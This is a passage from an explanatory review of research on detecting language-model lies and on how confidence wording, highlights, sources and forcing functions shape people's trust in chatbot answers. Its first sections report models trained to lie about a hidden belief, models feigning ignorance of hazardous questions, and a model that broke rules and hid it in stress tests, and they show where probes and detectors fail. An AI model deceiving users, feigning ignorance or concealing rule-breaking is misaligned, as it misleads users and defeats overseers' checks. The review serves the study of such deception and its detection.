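In the trained models, the standard probe still ranked a lie above an honest reply about 75% of the time (an AUROC of 0.75), but its classifications were little better than chance. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, and that threshold didn't suit the trained models. An outsider would have the same difficulty, because finding a better threshold requires examples of the model's lies.

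Training may not be the whole reason for the drop. The standard probe and the unrelated questions also did badly when the researchers prompted untrained models to keep the gender secret, so both methods may be poor at detecting this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in this test, which suggests that training did lower its accuracy.

The judge did best on the trained models, at 0.82, but it had the advantage of reading the models' written reasoning. The researchers had kept only replies in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief, so that they could be sure the models were lying. On prompted lies, all four methods tended to work better on more capable models. Whether the same holds for trained lies is unknown.

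### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues assembled a broader collection, Liars' Bench, in 2025. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven sets containing 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models. On most sets, standard probes performed close to chance when the threshold allowed them to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

In the hardest set, the models lie by answering "I don't know" to hazardous questions that they have answered correctly elsewhere, although abstention is usually a sign of honesty. Reading the text doesn't help, because 78 of one model's lies and 112 of its honest replies consisted of the same sentence. One standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on this set, meaning it usually ranked honest replies as more suspicious than lies.

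Al Zami and colleagues built a detector for these cases by comparing a model's internal states on questions it can answer with those on questions nobody can answer. It separated lies from identical honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. They also tested six detectors at thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest replies in each set. None caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

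If lies were rare, most of a lie detector's warnings would be false alarms, as with the confidence flag earlier. If 100 of 100,000 answers were lies, a detector that caught 47% of them and flagged 1% of the honest answers would give 47 correct warnings and 999 false ones.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes an attempt to make admissions more reliable by having the model report, in a confession separate from its answer, whether it misbehaved. Training rewards the answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and style, but rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the answer's reward. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained.

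The Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that a version of GPT-5 trained to confess was much more likely than the standard one to admit misbehaviour, such as cheating on impossible problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports that the model broke a rule and then hid it in only 4.4% of stress tests. How good that is depends on how often the model broke a rule, since it would have hidden about 9% of its violations if it broke one in half the tests, but 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

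A confession comes after the misconduct and doesn't prevent it. A model also can't confess to an error it represents as true, so most hallucinations from copied mistakes would presumably go unreported. The Center for AI Safety warns that confessions may become less useful if developers use them to train bad behaviour away, because that could favour both models that behave and models that hide their bad behaviour. eWEEK's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) calls the method a proof of concept.

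### Are the test examples really lies?

All these scores depend on the lies being labelled correctly. In November 2025 Smith and colleagues argued that nobody yet has the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception. They say an apparent lie may instead be a trained reflex, the result of a prompt that changed what the model represents as true, or role-play. Researchers often put a model in a fictional scenario to make it deceive, and it may be playing the part. Smith and colleagues raise the possibility of role-play about a MASK scenario in which hidden instructions supply the facts.

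They use the example of a dog that whines to go out and then plays in the garden to illustrate what better evidence would look like. The dog may be deceiving its owner about needing the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit is the more likely explanation. Researchers could likewise change what a model has reason to think its audience believes and see whether its behaviour changes, but would have to do this carefully for each kind of example.

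One reply is to define lying without requiring intent, as the definition for users does. Liars' Bench counts as a lie any statement that a model believes to be false, and von Klinski and colleagues count any that contradicts the default assistant's consistent answer, even in role-play. These definitions suit consumer warnings, but testing a detector on a model playing a flat-earther doesn't show whether it would catch a model that deceives to get its way, which is what Smith and colleagues want to know.

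Cooney and colleagues agree that many earlier models trained to "lie" may have held no contrary belief, so they checked whether their own models used the hidden belief in unfamiliar tasks. For example, they asked the models with a gender secret to translate sentences into French, where some word endings depend on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The newer of their two base models used the secret gender in 78% of such tasks, compared with 49% for a similar model from Liars' Bench.

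This evidence is better than most, but Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that it is circular. Proving that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection, so the test will never include lies that nobody can detect in any setting. Smith and colleagues accept labels based on written reasoning for current models, but doubt that such labels will be enough for future ones.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that today's lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They think a detector might still help auditors who also use other tools, even if it only responds to something that often accompanies lying.

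### What an ordinary user can reach

Ordinary users can't use most of these tools. Probes need access to the model's internal states, which the developer has, as does anyone who runs an open model on their own computers. The unrelated-questions classifier needs token probabilities and a set of known lies. A model needs special training to produce confessions, and users would see them only if the company chose to show them. Users can read a model's reasoning where the product displays it, but the judge that did well in the tests by Cooney and colleagues was a powerful model with a detailed prompt.

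Users can ask about a model's belief using only text, by pasting the question and answer into a new conversation and asking how likely the answer is to be correct. "Could you defend this?" is a worse question, because it prompts the model to report its commitment to the answer rather than its belief. Asad and colleagues used a similar method, but with open models and a fixed rating scale, so their results don't show how well it works in a commercial chatbot. A new conversation in the same product may also still contain the deployer's hidden instructions. If those instructions caused the lie, they could affect the second reply too.

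## Do people judge answers better when the model says how sure it is?

Chatbots don't usually display the confidence a model computes, so readers judge an answer by its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's information about its own errors reaches readers. They used multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2, and trivia questions with a small version of GPT-4o. For each answer, they recorded the model's confidence, using the probabilities of the answer letters for multiple choice and P(True) for trivia. They then had the model explain its answer.

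In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations. They estimated how likely each answer was to be right, without seeing the model's confidence. The table compares their estimates with that confidence. The "matched wording" rows come from a second experiment.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
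| ECE, readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC, model's confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC, readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC, readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in ECE between readers and model the calibration gap, and the difference in AUROC the discrimination gap. The calibration gap was large for multiple-choice questions and small for trivia. On the multiple-choice questions, readers overestimated how often the models were right. The discrimination gap was large for all three models. With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and those who thought they knew the subject did no better than the rest.

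In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanations also came in three lengths, which for GPT-3.5 were typically 115, 34 and 9 words. Readers were more confident in an answer when the opening phrase expressed more certainty and when the explanation was longer. The average AUROC, which measures how well readers' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 for the longest explanations and 0.57 for the shortest, so the extra text made answers more convincing without making errors easier to spot. Both figures are low because the opening phrase did not yet depend on the model's actual confidence.

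To simulate a model that hedges when it should, the researchers kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" with a confidence of 65% or less, or "sure" with a confidence above 75%. This closed 35% to 65% of the discrimination gap, depending on the model, and reduced readers' calibration error.

The true gain may be smaller, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings they used to measure it. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers' AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 instead of 0.694, which is still better than 0.589. The gain could also be larger, because no participant spent a whole session with a model whose hedges tracked its confidence, and someone who did might learn to pay more attention to them.

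### Knowing when to doubt an answer isn't enough

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge its answers better, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. After rating each of the model's multiple-choice answers, participants chose their own, and 82% of the time they picked the model's. When they picked a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

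Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found the same thing with an older kind of AI. They gave 72 online workers details of people from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and years of education, and asked whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. A program made its own prediction for each person. Participants practised on 20 cases and then decided 40 more, choosing between their own prediction and the program's. They earned five cents for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one.

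Half the participants also saw the program's confidence, stated as how often its prediction was right for similar people ("N times out of 10"). These figures were well calibrated. Participants who saw them adopted the program's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see them relied on it about equally at every confidence level. However, the participants who saw the figures made final decisions that were no more accurate than the other group's.

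The reason is that the same cases were difficult for both the program and the participants. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the program, which did better at every level of confidence. Participants already agreed with most of its high-confidence answers. They had good reason to doubt its low-confidence answers, but their own answers in those cases were even less accurate.

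Suppose a calibrated program is 90% sure on half of its yes-or-no questions and 60% sure on the other half, so it is right 75% of the time. A user follows it on the first half and answers the rest alone. If the user gets 55% of those right, the joint accuracy is (90 + 55)/2 = 72.5%, which is worse than always following the program. If the user can look things up and gets 80% right, the joint accuracy is 85%, even though the user's trust fits the program's reliability equally well in both cases.

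Low confidence alone is never a reason to switch to the other answer on a yes-or-no question, because a calibrated program that was less than 50% sure of "yes" would have answered "no". To correct the program, the user needs information that it lacks or has misused, and even that may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues told half the participants that the program they were using ignored marital status, which the participants could see. This made no significant difference to the participants' accuracy, probably because marital status improved the predictions so little. On test data, the program was right 83% of the time without it and 84% with it.

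### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up as they did so. The researchers chose questions that most people wouldn't know the answers to. Three of the four groups saw answers that the researchers had obtained from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four of them right and four wrong.

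One of these groups saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, the researchers added a hedge to half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The fourth group had no AI answers. The percentages below are estimates adjusted for differences among people and questions.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
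|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges lowered people's agreement with the AI by 6 points and raised their accuracy by 9. Impersonal hedges led to smaller changes that were not statistically significant. Even with first-person hedges, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The group without AI did best, mostly by searching the web, but its advantage was partly due to the AI being wrong half the time.

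The hedges helped even though the researchers had placed them at random, so that a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. They helped by making people more cautious in general, which is useful when half the answers are false. In the first-person group, this caution seems to have spread to answers without a hedge. When one of those answers was wrong, the group still got the question right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. The figure for the impersonal group was 32.8%, so impersonal hedges seem to have worked only on the answers that contained them. They lowered agreement with those answers from 84.7% to 70.9%, a larger drop than first-person hedges produced.

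Participants' explanations fit this pattern. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed hard questions or conflicting sources. Someone who thinks a system is weak has reason to doubt all its answers. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

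Later experiments have found less benefit. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used similar medical questions and also let people search. They divided 192 participants into four groups. One group saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, and two others saw scores for single words or reasoning steps. The bar made people less confident in their own answers but did not reliably make those answers more accurate. The groups were small, and the scores came from the model itself. The researchers kept poor scores in to reflect how current models behave.

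In a much larger experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with or without a sign of its confidence or sources. The signs again had only a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whatever sign came with them. These results don't conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, who measured the answers people gave rather than their impressions of the chatbot. A hedge that changes people's answers may still have little effect on what they think of a product.

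### Words or numbers

Most people find words a more natural way to express confidence than numbers, but they don't agree on what the words mean. One reader may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 90%. Steyvers and colleagues compared participants' ratings across nine combinations of phrase and length. The average correlation between two people's ratings was about 0.55 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.34 for trivia, so readers agreed only moderately, even on phrases as plain as "sure" and "not sure".

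Small changes of wording may also matter. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer introduced by various phrases.

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this list is large enough to be real, but the one between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may not be. All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so a 16-point difference would be four responses.

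Numbers are more precise, but readers have to know what they count. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 about a chatbot that displayed its confidence as a percentage. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Eight people are too few to show how common each reading is, but the interviews do show that people can interpret a figure like "85% confidence" in different ways. The wording that Zhang and colleagues used is clearer, because "N times out of 10" on similar cases specifies what the number counts.

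The format can also change how much confidence the model reports. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on cases where it should have been uncertain. The model expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words and in 80% when it had to give a number, because it nearly always chose the top of the scale. Readers might well trust the number more because it looks exact.

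Training can probably remove much of this difference. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), models trained to express uncertainty in numbers did about as well as those trained to use words, and slightly better on the study's own measure. The study also suggests tailoring hedges to each user, since people attach different probabilities to the same phrase. Developers would need to know how people interpret a wide range of phrases to do this. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a dataset made for this kind of purpose, in which a language model wrote the same answer at five levels of confidence and people rated the results.

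### Hedges in other languages

Hedging norms differ between languages, so a phrase that works as a warning in English may not work in translation. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person completed 30 trials in English and 30 in the other language. In each trial, they saw a hard geography question, such as the capital of Kiribati, and only the opening words of the AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Because they could not see the AI's answer, their choice could depend only on the phrase, the language and what they already knew.

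People relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on weak and moderate phrases more in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in ordinary Japanese, so a Japanese speaker may treat "I think" as politeness rather than a warning. GPT-4o also hedges more in Japanese. When researchers prompted it to show how sure it was, 59% of its Japanese expressions were weak, while nearly all of its English ones were moderate or strong. Counting hedges would therefore make the Japanese version look safer than it is.

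Rathi and colleagues estimated how often people would rely on a strongly worded answer that was wrong. They multiplied the rate at which people relied on strong wording by the error rate of strongly worded answers to a separate set of exam questions. For GPT-4o this gave 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These figures cover only strongly worded answers, which are the minority in Japanese, so they don't give the risk for Japanese answers in general. They also combine people's behaviour on geography questions with the model's errors on other subjects.

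Models rarely say how sure they are unless asked. According to earlier work cited by Rathi and colleagues, people rely on a plain "The answer is..." even more than on an emphatic one. Leaving out a hedge therefore has much the same effect as claiming to be certain.

### The cost of hedging

Adding hedges can keep a plain answer from sounding certain, but it also leads readers to reject some correct answers. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, when the model's answer was correct, people's accuracy was 89.2% with first-person hedges, compared with 92.9% without a hedge. With impersonal hedges it was 83.1%, compared with 94.8%.

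These losses can be set against the gains on wrong answers, which were 8.4 points for first-person hedges and 15.2 for impersonal ones. Let $f$ be the share of hedged answers that are false, $g$ the gain when the answer is false and $l$ the loss when it is true. Hedging an answer makes readers more accurate on average if

$$g f > l(1-f), \quad \text{that is,} \quad f > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

With these figures, a first-person hedge helps readers only if at least 31% of the hedged answers are false. For an impersonal hedge, the threshold is 43%. In the earlier example of an assistant with a 5% error rate, only 16% of the flagged answers were false. If the assistant put an impersonal hedge on all 225 of them, readers would avoid about 5 errors and lose about 22 right answers. With a 20% error rate, 47% of the flagged answers were false, so the same hedge would help slightly.

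The thresholds are rough because the estimates behind them are uncertain and readers may react differently to a system that is usually right. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If believing a false answer about a drug dose does far more harm than rejecting a true one, hedging is worthwhile at a much lower error rate.

Withholding every doubtful answer would also withhold many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a well-calibrated model is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5% by discarding low-confidence answers, it would have to discard more than half of its correct answers. Readers who ignored every hedged answer would lose as many correct ones.

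Deployers have a commercial reason to avoid hedges as well. First-person hedges lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while impersonal hedges did not lower it. A company could reasonably prefer the impersonal version for that reason, although it did less to improve accuracy. (Raters' preference for confident answers during training pushes in the same direction.)

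Readers may also stop noticing hedges that appear too often. The Japanese results are consistent with this, since people relied more on hedged replies in Japanese, where hedges are more common. But that comparison is between languages, so it doesn't show that an English speaker would start to ignore "I'm not sure" after seeing it many times.

### How far the results apply

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and paid people to answer questions somebody else had chosen. A patient with a real symptom has more reason to check an answer, though perhaps also more reason to believe a reassuring one. The participants came mostly from online work platforms. Kim and colleagues paid $5 for about 20 minutes and excluded 252 of their 656 responses, mainly to keep out bots and careless answers.

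The answers were fixed in advance, so participants couldn't ask a follow-up question or paste the reply into a new chat. The answers also contained far more errors than most users would see. Half the AI answers in the medical experiments were wrong, and so were 37% to 50% of the answers Steyvers and colleagues used. The researchers needed many errors to measure how people respond to them, but the high error rate makes caution look more useful than it would be with a more accurate assistant.

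None of the experiments tested deliberate lies. If a model lies and adds "I am sure", readers will probably rely on the answer as they would on any other confidently worded answer.

The experiments also don't show what happens over months of use. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, people forgave a low-confidence answer that turned out to be right, but one interviewee said he would probably stop using AI if a high-confidence answer was wrong. Users of a real product will sometimes find out which answers were wrong, and may learn from that how far to trust its hedges. But many errors go unnoticed, so users could also learn to trust an unreliable signal.

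## Which interface features help people find a false answer?

A hedge such as "I'm not sure" covers a whole answer, so readers can't tell from it which part to doubt or where to check. Deployers can add more specific features, such as coloured highlights on doubtful words, links to sources, or a step that makes users think before they see the answer. Researchers have mostly tested these features by showing people a mix of right and wrong AI answers and counting how many of each they accept.

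### Highlighting doubtful words and figures

The best result for highlighting comes from an experiment on car shopping. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had 120 people compare three pairs of SUVs using a search tool that ran on GPT-3. For each pair, they had to pick the car with more cargo space relative to its length. The tool was usually right about the first two pairs. On the third, its first reply often gave one car's cargo space with the rear seats up, which made a large car look small.

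One group saw plain text. A second group saw a figure in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and a third group also saw the other figures in green. On the misleading pair, 26% of the plain-text group chose the right car, compared with 53% of the red-only group and 58% of the group that saw both colours.

The highlights worked by making people ask follow-up questions. Among people in the plain-text group who typed the whole comparison into their first query, only 2 of 19 asked a useful follow-up on the second pair, where the tool was right, and only 2 of 19 on the third, where it was wrong. In the groups with highlights, 5 of 24 did so on the second pair and 15 of 31 on the third.

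These conditions favoured highlighting. The researchers made sure the errors came with low confidence, and they gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the third pair. Anyone who asked again was therefore likely to get the right figure, whereas a real chatbot might repeat its mistake. An ordinary search engine may still be safer. In an earlier experiment with a different model and no highlights, 93% of people using a search engine got the misleading comparison right, compared with 47% of those using the AI tool, but the search engine users took about 3.4 minutes per comparison and the AI users 1.6.

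Highlighting helps people find errors only if it marks the errors, and improbable words are often correct. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had 30 programmers correct faulty code written by Codex, an OpenAI model. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with the improbable parts highlighted, and one with the parts people were likely to edit highlighted. The two kinds of highlighting covered almost the same amount of code.

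In one task, Codex added a stray "0" to every result. The edit highlights marked only that "0", while the probability highlights marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". A low probability for such a word may mean only that several ways of beginning a step would work equally well.

| | No highlights | Improbable parts | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken (limit of 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
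| Tests the final code passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit highlights than with the probability highlights and found the edit highlights more useful, but the differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. Six other programmers had already corrected the same code, and the researchers highlighted whatever at least four of them had changed. A real coding tool wouldn't have this advantage, because it would have to predict the edits to code that nobody has corrected yet.

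### More detail, less checking

The medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues also tested whether showing uncertainty in finer detail helps. One group saw a bar for the whole answer, and a comparison group saw no uncertainty display. All four groups of 48 people read the same eight answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong, and could use links and a Google search panel.

Another group saw a diagram that connected the answer's main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score. The last group saw the answer with each word highlighted in red, darker for less probable words. These readers could point to a word to see its exact score, or move a slider to hide the lighter highlights.

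| | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Highlighting single words made people agree with the AI more often, and no display made them significantly more accurate. Because exactly half the AI's answers were wrong, we can work out roughly which answers people accepted. If $A$ is the share of answers people agreed with and $C$ the share they got correct, then

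$$\text{right answers accepted} = A + C - 0.5, \qquad \text{wrong answers accepted} = A - C + 0.5$$

Without a display, people accepted about 83% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones. When single words were highlighted, they accepted 88% and 58%. The highlights seem to have made the answers more convincing in general. Villavicencio and colleagues think the highlights reassured readers, who may have taken the unmarked words as confirmed.

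People who saw the diagram clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The other two displays didn't significantly change either figure. The researchers suggest that people used the diagram in place of an outside check. Its scores came from the same model as the answer, so reading them didn't verify the answer.

Accuracy barely changed when people checked much less, likely because the questions were hard and checking didn't always help. One participant reported verifying the answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got half of them wrong. In the car experiment, a red highlight marked a single number that people could correct with one more query, whereas someone who sees a red word in a medical explanation has to work out what to look up and then understand what they find.

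Participants disagreed about the highlighted words. Some found them a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called them "visual noise". Several complained that they couldn't tell where the scores came from or that the scores didn't match the quality of the answers. The scores were poor, and better ones might have had better effects.

### Explanations and contradictions

Chatbots usually give supporting details with their answers, which could help readers spot a mistake but could also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people, who each answered eight factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. The chatbot was wrong half the time, and its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers chose questions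 that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

| Shown with the answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. They also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. After a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, people said they would ask one 65.3% of the time, compared with 27.6% when the wrong answer came with an explanation.

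An explanation can also expose an error by contradicting the answer. One question asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The chatbot said yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this, and none of the explanations for right answers did.

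People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The questions themselves may explain part of this difference, since the contradictions arose by chance in only three of them. Still, people usually accepted an answer that they could have rejected without leaving the page. Kim and colleagues propose software that finds and highlights contradictions. On this evidence, it would catch only a minority of errors but would rarely flag a correct answer.

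Reasoning models can show another kind of explanation, the working they produce before an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

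| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full reasoning judged as many answers correctly as people who saw the arguments, and accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw nothing. The summary also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, though by less.

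The groups were also small. Each group's 25 people judged four wrong answers apiece, making about 100 judgements, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven judgements. The standard error of that gap is about seven percentage points, so chance alone would often produce a gap this large. Showing both sides deserves a larger test.

The same study gives a reason to distrust people's sense that an explanation is helpful. Participants said that 83.0% of the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, even though a different model had written those arguments afterwards. They said the same of the full reasoning in only 56.5% of cases. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

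### Sources, and citations that don't support the claim

In the Theta experiment, sources, unlike explanations, both lowered agreement with wrong answers (from 78.2% to 68.2%) and raised agreement with right ones (from 67.2% to 73.4%). The rise for right answers wasn't statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was.

Participants opened a source in about a quarter of the cases where they had any, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question, and they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Because participants chose whether to click, some of the difference between the groups may reflect who they were or how doubtful they already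 felt.

Adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of the benefit for wrong answers, but people then accepted more of the right ones. Which version is better depends on how often the assistant is wrong. By the earlier formula for hedges, sources alone lead to more correct answers only if the share of false answers is above

$$\frac{6.5}{8.7 + 6.5} \approx 43\%$$

where 6.5 points is what people lose on right answers without the explanation and 8.7 is what they gain on wrong ones. Few assistants are wrong that often. A deployer might still leave out the explanation where a false answer does much more harm than a rejected true one. Kim and colleagues suggest a compromise, which is to keep the explanation but put the sources above it.

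All the sources in this experiment were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. The EBU's study of news answers showed that citations in actual products are often worse. Someone who opens a source and finds that it doesn't support the answer has good reason to doubt the answer. A few participants in the medical experiment became suspicious when links were broken or irrelevant.

Readers who don't open the link get no such warning, and the link may reassure them. Some of Theta's users wrote that sources made an answer more credible, and sources raised people's confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale when the answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues suspect that bad citations could therefore increase overreliance, though they didn't test this. If people open sources only a quarter of the time, a citation that doesn't support its claim would probably mislead more readers than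 it alerts.

### Making people think first

Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make an answer harder to accept without thinking. For example, an interface might delay the AI's advice or ask users for their own answer before showing the model's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that these features reduced overreliance on AI advice significantly more than simple explanations did.

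In the study, people tended to perform better with the designs they liked and trusted less, which gives a company a reason to leave the more effective designs out. Making people stop and think also mainly helped those with a high "need for cognition", psychologists' term for a tendency to seek out and enjoy mental effort. The people least inclined to check an answer may therefore benefit least from these designs.

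Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both overreliance and the rejection of good advice among 400 people. The tasks were to answer two hard logic questions from the American law-school entrance exam and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in photographs of jars. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again.

One group saw plain advice. A second saw advice that always ended with a reminder to verify it. A third saw advice with improbable words highlighted in red or pink. A fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

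The researchers counted only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, any movement towards the advice counts as following it in the figures below.

| | Plain advice | Reminder to verify | Highlighted words | Final answer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: followed good advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Logic: resisted bad advice | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
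| Jars: followed good advice | 91% | 91% | 93% | 67% |
| Jars: resisted bad advice | 15% | 22% | 23% | 43% |

Withholding the answer significantly improved people's resistance to bad advice in both tasks. In the jar task, however, they also ignored much more of the good advice, perhaps because they thought a simple calculation wasn't worth the trouble. Highlighting significantly improved resistance on the logic questions. People also followed good advice less often there, by 14 points, but that drop wasn't statistically significant. No feature significantly changed people's overall accuracy in either task.

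The formula for hedges also shows when these features help. On the logic questions, highlighting gains 18 points when the advice is bad and loses 14 when it is good, so it helps only if more than 44% of the conflicting advice is bad. Withholding the answer gains 19 points and loses 8, so its threshold is 30%. These thresholds apply only when a person has already reached a different answer, and in those cases the AI is more likely than usual to be wrong. When someone disagrees with a chatbot on a subject they know well, the chance that it is wrong could easily be above 30%, but for a beginner it probably wouldn't be.

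Everyone in this experiment, including the group with plain advice, had to commit to an answer first. Bo and colleagues point out that this is already a form of cognitive forcing. The features might have more effect on the many users who now go straight to the chatbot.

### Permanent warnings

The simplest feature is a fixed notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Bo and colleagues tested something similar, a reminder to verify the answer, but they put it at the end of every answer, where it is harder to miss than small print under the chat box.

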